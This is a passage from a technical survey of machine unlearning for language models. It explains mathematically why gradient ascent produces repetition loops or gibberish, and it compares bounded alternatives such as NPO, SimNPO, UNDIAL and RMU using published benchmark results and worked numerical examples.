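Honoré's statistic is usually in the hundreds or thousands, so $1/HS$ is close to zero and has practically no influence. The score is therefore roughly the sum of perplexity and Brunet's index. A long loop fails because its Brunet's index is high, and gibberish fails because its perplexity is high.

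The table shows the formula applied to individual answers from *ReLearn*, using the perplexity and the two vocabulary statistics published for each. The first three answer the question about contacting Priya Gupta, and the last two answer a question about the award nominations of Marco Rossi, another invented author.

| Answer | Perplexity | Brunet's index | Linguistic Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model, with the private addresses | 7.43 | 8.34 | 0.160 |
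| "at", repeated | 1.22 | 128 | 0.023 |
| Fluent and vague, no private details | 46.74 | 6.64 | 0.053 |
| Starts with "Besides the", then mostly "at" | 2.09 | 35.89 | 0.073 |
| A full sentence with a stray "at at" | 35.96 | 7.13 | 0.065 |

The long loop correctly ranks last, but the fluent, vague answer scores lower than both damaged answers about Rossi because of its perplexity.

The score also depends on the length of the loop. If the model had stopped after ten repetitions of "at", Brunet's index would be 10. With a perplexity of 1.3, the score would be 0.21, better than the intact model's. Longer loops score worse, and the experimenter sets the maximum answer length.

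On Llama-2 with the KnowUnDo data, the average Linguistic Scores matched the quality of the text fairly well. On forget prompts, the intact model scored 0.15 and the paper's method 0.12, while the variants of gradient ascent and NPO scored between 0.01 and 0.09. On Gemma-2-2B, however, a broken model had a better Linguistic Score and perplexity than the paper's method. This model came from a variant of gradient ascent that kept it close to its original predictions on the retain set. Its Linguistic Score of 0.13 and perplexity of 12.3 were near the intact model's 0.16 and 10.0, but GPT-4o rated the fluency of its answers at 1.04 on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper's method had a Linguistic Score of 0.08, a perplexity of 25.3 and a fluency of 4.87.

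### Perplexity relative to the intact model

A raw perplexity is hard to interpret partly because the normal value varies. The intact Llama-2 models in *ReLearn* averaged 8.6 on KnowUnDo forget prompts and 17 on TOFU. Dividing the unlearned model's perplexity by the intact model's on the same prompts removes this difference, and a ratio of 1 means no change.

Loops then have ratios below 1, and gibberish has ratios above 1. Gradient ascent with retain training had a ratio of 0.15 on KnowUnDo with Llama-2 and 0.17 on TOFU, although the raw figures were 1.3 and 2.8. Gradient ascent with the constraint on the original predictions had a ratio of 6.3 on KnowUnDo. The paper's proposed method had 1.7. An evaluator needs both a lower and an upper limit, because a rule that only rejects high ratios would accept every loop.

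The ratio also has the other weaknesses of perplexity. The Gemma-2 model that GPT-4o rated at 1.04 for fluency had a ratio of 1.2, while the readable answers from the paper's own method had 2.5. One cause could be that the effects of loops and unlikely tokens on perplexity cancel out. If each model scores its own answers, a change in the ratio can come from the text or from the model's confidence. If the intact model scores both sets of answers, only the text varies.

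No single measure reliably detects both main forms of degenerate text, so it makes sense to use one that detects repetition together with one that detects unlikely tokens.

| Measure | Catches repetition loops? | Catches high-entropy gibberish? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(clean) from the gibberish classifier | Should, but untested on loops | Yes | Ignores the question and any lost knowledge |
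| Perplexity of the output, scored by the unlearned model | No, loops score best | Usually | Rewards confidence in bad text |
| Perplexity of the output, scored by another model | No | Yes | Penalizes fluent but unusual answers |
| Perplexity of ordinary text, scored by the unlearned model | No | No | Misses both when only forget prompts trigger them |
| Share of the most frequent 4-gram | Exact loops, but not numbered ones | No | Flags short answers |
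| Token entropy | Exact loops, numbered ones weakly | No, random tokens score best | Prefers random tokens to prose |
| Linguistic Score | Long loops only | Yes, if perplexity is high | Can rate vague, fluent answers below damaged ones |
| Perplexity ratio to the intact model | Yes, with a lower limit | Yes, with an upper limit | A mixture of both can look normal |

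## Why gradient ascent breaks generation

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. Ordinary training raises the probability of each next token in the training texts, and gradient ascent lowers it for the texts in the forget set. Written as a quantity to minimize, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. The hope is that if training on those texts taught the model the facts, running it in reverse will take them out again. The formula has no term for what the model should write instead, and most of the damage follows from that.

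### The push on each token

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is enough to look at one token. Call the token in the forget set the target, $t$. Softmax gives it the log-probability $\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq t).$$

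Minimizing means stepping against these derivatives, so one step of size $\eta$ lowers the target's logit by $\eta(1-p_t)$ and raises every other token's logit by $\eta p_j$. The most probable of the other tokens therefore gains most, and because the step also raises its probability, it gains more on the next one.

The table applies this rule with $\eta = 1$ to the earlier example, in which "Carmen Montenegro writes historical" has four possible next tokens and "fiction" is the one to forget. The loss is $-\log p_t$, which ordinary training would reduce.

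| Step | fiction | novels | romance | running | Loss on "fiction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 11% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 65% | 26% | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 32% | 56% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 2.9% | 91% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 9.3 |

"Novels" becomes more probable than "fiction" at the fifth step of gradient ascent and then ends up with nearly all the probability, including what "romance" had gained. If a retrained model would have spread its probability over several genres, the closest match to it was around the fifth step. By the tenth step, the unlearned model is more certain of "novels" than it ever was of "fiction".

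### Why nothing stops it

In ordinary training the push on the target is also $1-p_t$, but upwards, so it weakens as the model learns. In gradient ascent it gets stronger as the target's probability falls. In the example it starts at 0.17, because the model still gives the target a probability of 0.83, and reaches 0.97 by the seventh step. After that it stays at about 1 however small the probability becomes.

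The loss has no upper limit either. From the tenth step on, the logit of "fiction" falls by 1 per step and that of "novels" rises by 1, so the loss grows by 2 per step. After thirty steps it would be close to 50, although the model would have stopped predicting "fiction" long before. On OPT-1.3B, Yao and colleagues saw the loss on harmful answers pass 60 after about 200 batches.

*Negative Preference Optimization* contains a proof that the parameters move away from their starting point at a constant speed. If $\theta^{(t)}$ is the model after $t$ steps and $n_f$ the number of forget examples, then

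$$C_1\,\frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n_f}} \;\le\; \big\|\theta^{(t)} - \theta_{\text{init}}\big\|_{X^\top X} \;\le\; C_2\,\frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n_f}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The rows of $X$ are the forget examples, and the subscript means that the distance is how far the model's scores on those examples have moved in total. Twice as many steps give twice the distance. Under the bounded loss that the paper proposes, the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

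The proof covers a much simpler model than a language model. It assumes:

- logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes using a single layer of weights;
- no more forget examples than input dimensions, with no example a combination of the others;
- examples of limited length that are almost perpendicular to one another, so that unlearning one barely affects the rest;
- starting weights of limited size, and plain gradient descent with a fixed step size.

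The theorem can't predict how fast a real model collapses, because TOFU questions about one author share most of their wording, which makes them far from perpendicular, and because the paper's language-model experiments used AdamW, which rescales the gradients. The experiments do show the same kind of behaviour, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse. When Llama-2-7B-Chat had to forget two TOFU authors, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth step and then dropped sharply. With larger forget sets, it rose but never passed 0.05, then fell again, so in practice the method depends on stopping early.

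### Where the probability goes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, describe a "squeezing effect", in which probability taken from the forgotten answer moves to rephrasings of it. They collected alternative answers to TOFU forget prompts from the original model and sorted them by probability. A language model acting as judge rated the most probable alternatives closest in meaning to the answer the model should forget. During gradient ascent, these alternatives first became more probable, then collapsed with the rest of the model. Under NPO they stayed probable. When asked which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, an NPO model replied "She mainly writes in English", the fact it should have forgotten.

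The table above shows the same effect with single tokens. It also shows why a low probability for the original answer is weak evidence of forgetting. After the loss passed 60 in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, OPT-1.3B had lost the particular insults in the forget set but still gave an insult when asked for one.

*ReLearn* describes a "probability seesaw" that begins like the squeezing effect: training suppresses the top token, and the next candidates rise. Continued training then suppresses those candidates too, until the probability lies on random tokens. This happens when a model has several strong candidates, as Llama-2 does on the KnowUnDo questions. After unlearning with NPO, Llama-2's original second choice ranked first, and the model answered a question about Isabella Marquez's e-mail address with the right address except for one letter. After gradient ascent, the probability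 had moved to unrelated tokens.

The first stage may have been missing in Gemma-2 because the model put nearly all its probability on one token. Suppose the target token has 99% and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 1% equally. Gradient ascent raises all 1,000 logits by the same tiny amount, so no runner-up emerges. Once the target's probability has fallen to near zero, each of the other tokens has about 0.1%, and the output is high-entropy gibberish.

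The logit rule can't explain the seesaw's second stage, when the tokens that had become most likely fall. In the first table, gradient ascent has no term that lowers "novels", which ends up at 99.6%. A likely reason for the fall is that a language model can't change its logits one at a time. At each position it computes an internal vector, the state, and a token's logit is the dot product of the state with a fixed output vector for that token. Lowering the logit of "fiction" moves the state away from that word's output vector. This also lowers tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction, as those of related words often do, and it can raise an unrelated token whose vector points the other way.

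Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "fiction", (0.4, 0.4) for "novels", (0.2, 0.2) for "romance" and (−0.25, 1) for "running", and the state starts at (4, 1). The logits again start at 4, 2, 1 and 0, but this time each step of gradient ascent changes the state, which changes the logits.

| Step | fiction | novels | romance | running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 11% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 70% | 18% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
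| 9 | 34% | 26% | 11% | 29% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 91% |

The probability of "novels" rises at first and then falls along with that of "fiction", and the token that was least probable at the start ends up most probable. With other vectors, that token could have been "novels", so the example shows only that the runner-up can rise and then fall even when the loss has no term that penalizes it. In a real model, gradient ascent also changes the parameters of every layer, which all prompts share.

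The two accounts therefore apply to different stages of training and different kinds of original model. Squeezing should dominate when training is short or the push fades, and when the original model had good alternatives to the exact answer. The seesaw should take over when unbounded ascent continues, and it should start almost immediately when the model had memorized a single answer. The timing in Yao and colleagues' experiment fits this order. OPT-1.3B gave reworded harmful answers after about 200 batches and only blanks after about 1,000.

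Neither account settles whether the final distribution is flat or peaked. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) measured the entropy of the first answer token on multiple-choice questions, using Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B after unlearning biosecurity texts. Entropy was extremely low after gradient ascent and NPO, and the models gave very high logits to a few tokens that were rare or unrelated to the question. This looks more like a distribution with "running" at 91% than one with 1,000 tokens at 0.1% each. A peaked distribution could also explain why a model can repeat one absurd word. When Li and colleagues asked a Llama-3.2 model about the jobs of a TOFU author's parents, it produced a long run of "always". But the measurement covers only one token in one question format, and the Gemma-2 results in *ReLearn* suggest flat distributions. The starting model and the length of training may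 both matter.

### Changes inside the model

In the layer-by-layer analysis where "at" replaced "address" after layer 20, *ReLearn* also measured how far each layer's prediction was from the final one. This distance changed gradually from layer to layer in the intact model, but abruptly in the models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO. *ReLearn* interprets the abrupt change to mean that the later layers no longer use the meaning that the earlier ones extracted from the question.

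They also mapped which of the model's connections contributed most to its predictions. No connection in the intact model passed a strict threshold, but the unlearned models had stronger connections tied to the wording of questions, such as "How does … background". The unlearned models seem to have learned to react to a type of question, which would put harmless questions with the same wording at risk too.

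This analysis is suggestive, but its "gradient ascent" model, the one that wrote "at" 128 times, also had retain training and selective updates. The published layer traces come from a single prompt.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, looked at the updates themselves. Their G-effect estimates whether a training step helps or harms the model on a given set of data $D$:

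$$e = \nabla_\theta R(D;\theta)^\top\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u(D_f;\theta),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary prediction loss on $D$ and $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the unlearning objective. A negative value means that the step raises the loss on $D$. A good objective should have strongly negative values on the forget set and values of zero or more on everything else. On the forget set, gradient ascent can only have a negative value or zero, because its objective is the loss with the sign reversed and $e$ is then minus the squared length of the gradient. The interesting value is the one for the other data.

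In one experiment, gradient ascent was run on Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps to remove 10 TOFU authors. The G-effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000, and the G-effect on the remaining data followed a similar curve on a similar scale. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. Later values were closer to zero, but the model had not recovered, because the effects of all steps add up. The slow start matches the four-token example, in which the gradient is small while the model still gives the correct answer a high probability.

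Wang and colleagues blame a factor that appears when the gradient is written as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_t = \frac{1}{p_t}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_t.$$

As $p_t$ falls, the factor $1/p_t$ grows without limit, but the push on the token's own logit stays nearly constant. The derivative of $p_t$ with respect to that logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$, and multiplying it by $1/p_t$ gives $1-p_t$, as before. The factor therefore explains why the push on already forgotten tokens doesn't fade, but not why the G-effect became so large. Part of the growth must come from the rest of the network, perhaps because the logits became more sensitive to changes in the parameters.

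The G-effect was strongest in layers 1 to 11, which Wang and colleagues associate with general knowledge, and much weaker in the middle and deep layers. The output layer also had large values, which did not return to zero. They suggest that training kept scaling up this layer's numbers to lower an objective that has no minimum. *ReLearn* found the visible failure after layer 20, but the two results do not necessarily conflict. The G-effect shows which parameters cause the damage when they change, while the layer traces show where the wrong word first appears, so a fault in layer 5 could well surface in layer 21.

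### What a retain loss adds

The retain term in the usual unlearning objective can be the ordinary training loss on the retained answers or a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions are from the original model's.

Either term pulls the model back when its answers to retained questions get worse, so the pull is weakest while the model is intact. If a retained token has a probability of 99%, ordinary training pushes its logit up by only 0.01, while gradient ascent pushes a token the model has already forgotten down by almost 1. The retain loss therefore responds only after some damage, and Li and colleagues note that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates.

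*Negative Preference Optimization* includes a test on a small artificial classification task with 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples. The experimenters chose learning rates that kept training stable, but the model's predictions on the retain set still drifted further and further from those of the retrained model, with or without the retain loss. On TOFU, Wang and colleagues combined gradient ascent with a KL penalty:

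| Authors to forget | Model utility, Phi-1.5 | Model utility, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

It is not clear which retain term works better. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary training on normal text preserved performance poorly and that the KL penalty worked best. In *ReLearn*'s TOFU experiment, however, Llama-2 kept 23% of the facts it was meant to retain after gradient ascent with ordinary training and 2% with the KL penalty, compared with 94% before unlearning.

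The choice of retain text also matters. Yao and colleagues warn that if the forget set contains questions and answers and the retain set contains book passages, the model can learn a shortcut, choosing its behaviour by the format of the prompt. They therefore matched the formats of the two sets.

The retain loss has no direct effect on forget prompts. It can help indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters to build sentences about forgotten and retained authors. *Negative Preference Optimization* reports some evidence for this, but only with its bounded loss. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and model utility. The paper suggests that the retain loss preserved the usual form of an answer while the forget loss removed the facts. At a weight of 5, forget quality dropped again. The constant push of plain gradient ascent would probably overwhelm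 this indirect help eventually.

### What a mismatched answer adds

Yao and colleagues also tried to give the lost probability somewhere to go. Their full objective is

$$\epsilon_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}} + \epsilon_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}} + \epsilon_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}}.$$

The first term is gradient ascent. The second trains the model to answer each forget prompt with responses taken at random from the normal data, and the third is the KL penalty on normal prompts. The random responses are unrelated to the forget prompts but grammatical, and Yao and colleagues expected them to help the model keep its ability to form sentences.

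The logit rule shows when this can work. Suppose the target is already gone and the random responses start equally often with token $a$ and token $b$. One step then changes the gap between their logits by

$$\eta\,(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)(p_a - p_b).$$

If gradient ascent has the larger weight, the leading token pulls further ahead, as "novels" did, but if the mismatch term does, the gap closes and the model can still choose among sensible first words. The target's logit keeps falling in both cases, so the mismatch term redirects the probability but leaves the loss unbounded.

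The results were mixed. Yao and colleagues measured diversity, the share of distinct tokens in the answers, after unlearning harmful replies:

| Model | Before unlearning | Ascent and KL penalty | With mismatched answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

The term helped the smallest model, whose share of harmful answers rose from 1% to 6%, but did little for OPT-2.7B. It lowered the diversity of Llama 2's output, and more than 80% of the text became one repeated character. Llama 2's diversity was high without the term, but this doesn't prove that it was writing well, since random tokens also score high on diversity. In the Harry Potter experiment, mismatched answers did not change the diversity of any of the three models' output.

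## Negative preference optimization and other bounded losses

Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength against answers the model has already unlearned. *Negative Preference Optimization* proposed a loss, NPO, that pushes less as the model unlearns an answer. NPO adapts direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which people prefer one and reject the other. NPO treats every answer to be forgotten as a rejected one and drops the preferred answer.

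### The loss and its weight

The loss compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before unlearning, the reference model. If $r$ is the probability the model now gives to a forget answer, divided by the probability the reference model gives to it, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}.$$

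The ratio starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets, so the loss falls toward 0 and can't go lower. The positive number $\beta$ sets how soon the push fades. The gradient is the one from gradient ascent, multiplied for each example by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

| Probability of the answer, relative to the start | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
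| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| One hundredth | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| One ten-billionth | almost 0 | 0.18 |

With $\beta = 1$, an answer at a hundredth of its original probability gets only 2% of the push that gradient ascent would apply. For long answers, the push would weaken far too early, because the ratio of current to original probability multiplies the changes in all the answer's tokens. If the probability of each token in a 40-token answer drops from 90% to 80%, the answer is already at about a hundredth of its original probability. If each token drops to 50%, the ratio is below one ten-billionth. This helps explain why experimenters use small values of $\beta$, typically around 0.1.

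As $\beta$ approaches 0, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For small $\beta$, $r^\beta$ is about $1 + \beta \log r$, so the weight approaches $2/(1+1) = 1$ for every example. The loss itself contains a constant, $(2/\beta)\log 2$, which has no effect on training. Without it, the loss approaches

$$\log r = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x),$$

which is the gradient ascent loss minus a number that doesn't depend on the current model.

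### Why slower divergence is not stopping

The theorem on the speed of gradient ascent has a counterpart for NPO. It rests on the same assumptions, chiefly logistic regression on almost perpendicular examples, and adds that the step size $\eta$ can be at most 1. After $t$ steps on $n_f$ forget examples,

$$C_1\sqrt{n_f}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{C_2\,\eta t}{n_f} + 1\Big) \le \big\|\theta^{(t)} - \theta_{\text{init}}\big\|_{X^\top X} \le C_1\sqrt{n_f}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{C_3\,\eta t}{n_f} + 1\Big),$$

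where the constants depend on $\beta$ and on the limits assumed for the examples and the starting weights.

Under NPO, the drop in an answer's log-probability grows roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps, so it slows down but has no upper limit. If each step of gradient ascent lowers the log-probability by 1, the answer's probability falls to a tenth of its original value after 2.3 steps, a hundredth after 4.6 and a thousandth after 6.9. NPO with $\beta = 1$ needs about 6, 52 and 500 steps for the same reductions. Each further factor of ten takes about ten times as long, but enough training can reduce the probability by any factor.

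The slowing effect may be weaker in practice than the theorem implies. The TOFU experiments used the optimizer AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the weights of all forget examples shrink together, AdamW should partly undo this by scaling the updates back up. A retain loss would limit this rescaling, because AdamW scales the combined gradient, and the forget part would then be a small share of it.

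On MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget a set of BBC news articles, *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that NPO also collapsed, but later than gradient ascent. In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Llama-2-7B scored 0 on questions about the articles it should have kept after NPO without a retain loss, while the retrained model scored 55. Adding a retain loss raised the score to 40.5, but the model then scored 54.6 on the articles it should have forgotten, far above the retrained model's 33.1.

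### What NPO wrote on TOFU

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tested each method by training Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes over the forget set. When the model had to forget 20 authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that reached forget quality above 0.05 while largely keeping the model's utility. With more weight on the retain loss, it could also forget 100 or 180 of the 200 authors with model utility above 0.55.

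NPO with a retain loss also produced better text than gradient ascent, which often produced gibberish. On forget prompts, the published NPO answers had sentence templates similar to those of the true answers but gave the wrong facts. Answers to other questions were fluent and correct.

The experimenters also tracked the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the forget set and the original ones. It grew rapidly under gradient ascent. Under NPO it rose much more slowly and levelled off at a moderate value, which they took as a sign that the model still wrote well but got the facts wrong. The learning rate fell steadily during the run, which flattens any curve towards the end, but gradient ascent used the same schedule and still diverged.

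The claim that NPO's text is fluent rested on sample answers, with no score for the writing, and later ratings by judge models conflict with that claim. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied NPO with a retain loss to Llama-2-7B-Chat to make it forget ten TOFU authors. When asked for an author's name, the model repeated that the name was not disclosed. German words such as "Hinweis" ("note") and "Unterscheidung" ("distinction") appeared in the middle of English answers. When asked about Raven Marais's writing style, the model repeated "running", a word that Maini and colleagues' model had also produced about the same author. This suggests the word depends more on the model and the question than on the unlearning method.

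### SimNPO: dropping the reference model

Fan and colleagues traced two of NPO's weaknesses to the reference model. One appears at the start of unlearning, when the model and its reference are identical, so every example has a weight of 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. They found that model utility dropped most in these early stages.

The other weakness is that the ratio measures how much an answer's probability has changed, but not how well the model knew the answer before unlearning. The SimNPO paper tested this by training a model on only half of a forget set and then running unlearning on all of it. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had learned. SimNPO reached 0.70 on both.

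SimNPO works as follows:

1. Take the log-probability of the forget answer and divide it by the number of tokens, $|y|$. This gives the log of the average probability per token, $\bar p$ (a geometric mean).
2. Put $\bar p$ where NPO has the ratio $r$. The loss becomes $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + \bar p^{\,\beta})$, which also can't fall below 0.
3. Train on this loss together with an ordinary retain loss. (The full formula also has a margin setting, but Fan and colleagues left it at 0 because higher values cost utility.)

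The weight on the gradient is now

$$W' = \frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}.$$

With $\beta = 2.5$, the first factor is 0.99 when the average token has a probability of 99%, 0.30 at 50% and 0.006 at 10%. An answer the model barely knew therefore gets little weight from the start. The factor $1/|y|$ gives each token of a 10-token answer four times the weight of a token in a 40-token answer. Fan and colleagues wanted this weighting because NPO had worked worse on short answers, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 on the longer half.

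The table shows their results for forgetting ten authors. The last column shows how closely the model's answers about retained authors match the wording of the correct answers.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
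| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Both bounded methods, NPO and SimNPO, barely lowered model utility, although the overlap on retained authors fell by about half. SimNPO's sample answers were closer than NPO's to the retrained model's, with less repetition and no stray German. But SimNPO also kept repeating "running" when asked about Marais. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, which included the gibberish classifier, SimNPO and NPO were nearly tied.

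SimNPO still moves away from the original model at about the same logarithmic rate as NPO, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that some loss of utility is therefore inevitable. When they removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 59% to 48% with SimNPO and to 44% with NPO.

The name SimNPO doesn't always refer to the same training setup. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as having no explicit retain objective, whereas Fan and colleagues combined it with one. Since the retain loss affects how well a model writes, fluency results for the two versions aren't directly comparable.

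### UNDIAL: a fixed target

Dong and colleagues argue that NPO is hard to stop at the right moment because its loss has no target to settle on. Their method, UNDIAL, creates one from the model's own predictions:

1. Run a frozen copy of the original model on the forget text and record its logits at every position.
2. Subtract a fixed number $\gamma$ from the logit of the token that actually comes next in the text.
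3. Apply softmax to get a new probability distribution.
4. Train the model to match that distribution with ordinary cross-entropy.

In the Carmen Montenegro example, subtracting 10 from the logit of "fiction" gives target probabilities of about 0.02% for "fiction", 67% for "novels", 24% for "romance" and 9% for "running". The push on each logit is the difference between its target and current probabilities, so it reaches zero when the model matches the target. "Novels" and "romance" keep the ratio they had in the original model, whereas gradient ascent put 99.6% on "novels". A larger $\gamma$ changes almost nothing, since the target probability of "fiction" is already close to zero.

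However, the unsuitable word "running" rises from 1.5% to 9%. The target can only be as good as the original model's other options. If that model had put nearly all its probability on one token and spread the rest thinly, as Gemma-2 may have done, UNDIAL would train it to write high-entropy gibberish.

Dong and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model, using passages it was known to have memorized. They scored its writing on continuations of 5,000 Wikipedia passages, which were unrelated to the memorized text. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, and higher is better.

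| Method | Reproduction of memorized text | MAUVE | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 | 0.035 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 epochs | 0.000 | 0.004 | 3.4 | 0.990 |
| NPO, 1 epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 | 0.077 |
| NPO, 2 epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 | 0.138 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 | 0.010 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 | 0.005 |
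| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 64.6 | 0.005 |

After one epoch (one pass over the forget set), NPO was as good as the mildest UNDIAL setting. After a second epoch its MAUVE score collapsed, although its perplexity was almost the same as the original model's. UNDIAL's scores fell more gradually, and raising $\gamma$ from 10 to 30 made little difference, as expected from the arithmetic. The description of NPO in this experiment includes no retain loss, so NPO could probably have done better.

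UNDIAL also caused some damage. At $\gamma = 10$, perplexity was almost four times the original, and a sample about a video game rambled, with phrases such as "their equipment and equipment". Larger models degraded less. At the same setting, a model with 1.3 billion parameters had its MAUVE score fall only from 0.781 to 0.736 and its perplexity rise from 10.5 to 15.3. Dong and colleagues did not report fluency scores on forget prompts.

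### Smoothed gradient ascent

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* tries to stabilize gradient ascent by adding substitute texts instead of bounding the loss. For each forget passage from Harry Potter, GPT-4o-mini wrote similar passages without the protected content. The smoothing rate, $r$, sets the weights of the forget passage and its substitutes in training. The useful values in this experiment were negative, which strengthens ascent on the forget passage and trains the model normally on the substitutes. With two substitutes and $r = -2$, the coefficients are about −2.33 for the forget passage and +0.67 for each substitute.

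The coefficients always add up to −1, so ascent outweighs the training on substitutes however the rate is set, and the loss still has no lower limit. The perplexity of Wikipedia passages, scored by the unlearned model, shows how far the method helps:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 47.3 | about 10⁷¹ |
| Smoothed gradient ascent, lowest value | 11.5 | about 670,000 |
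| NPO | 9.0 | 19.7 |

Smoothing repaired most of the damage to Llama-2 but not to OPT-2.7B. The smoothed OPT model was still worse than random guessing, which would give a perplexity of about 50,000, the size of its vocabulary. NPO did better on both models, at least on this unrelated text.

### What a bound cannot fix

For each forget example, the NPO and SimNPO losses depend only on the probability the model assigns to the answer it should forget. A model that replaces "fiction" with "novels" and one that replaces it with "running" have the same loss if "fiction" is equally unlikely in both.

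The gradient doesn't favour the sensible word either, because the weight changes the length of each example's gradient but not its direction. With one forget example, small steps and no retain loss, NPO passes through the same series of models as gradient ascent, but more slowly. If that series leads from "novels" to "running", NPO will also reach "running" eventually. This may be why Llama-2 models answered "at at at" after both methods in *ReLearn*.

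NPO has an advantage when there are many examples to forget, because its gradient shrinks on answers the model has already unlearned while training continues on the others. The retain loss also has more influence once the forget gradient is weak. It probably supplied the sentence structure of the wrong answers on TOFU, since the forget loss would not have penalized "running" in place of any of the invented names.

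## Methods that scramble activations or flatten predictions

NPO and SimNPO limit how strongly training suppresses an answer, but their losses don't specify what the model should write instead. Two other families of methods do set a target, though neither target corresponds to a readable sentence. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on forget text toward a fixed random vector. Entropy maximization pushes the predicted probabilities toward a uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely.

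### How RMU works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it carries a vector of a few thousand numbers, the activation, and every layer adds its own contribution to that vector. After the last layer, the vector is the state whose dot products with the output vectors give the logits. RMU intervenes partway up the stack:

1. Choose a layer $\ell$. Draw a random vector $u$ with entries between 0 and 1, scale it to length 1 and keep it fixed.
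2. Run forget text through the model and penalize the squared distance between its activations at layer $\ell$ and the target $c\,u$.
3. Run retain text through the model and a frozen copy of the original, and penalize the squared distance between their activations at that layer.
4. Change the weights to lower the sum of the two penalties.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|h(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\big\|^2,$$

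where $h$ is the activation in the model under training, $h_0$ the one in the frozen copy, $x_f$ a forget text and $x_r$ a retain text. The gradient of the first term with respect to the activation is $2(h - c\,u)$, so the push fades to zero on arrival.

The scaling coefficient $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The retain weight $\alpha$ has to be large because even a small drift on retain text is harmful. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, used $c = 7.5$, $\alpha = 1200$ and 150 training steps for Zephyr-7B. With that weight, a drift of 0.1 on retain text adds $1200 \times 0.01 = 12$ to the loss, about half as much as forget activations at a distance of 5 from their target.

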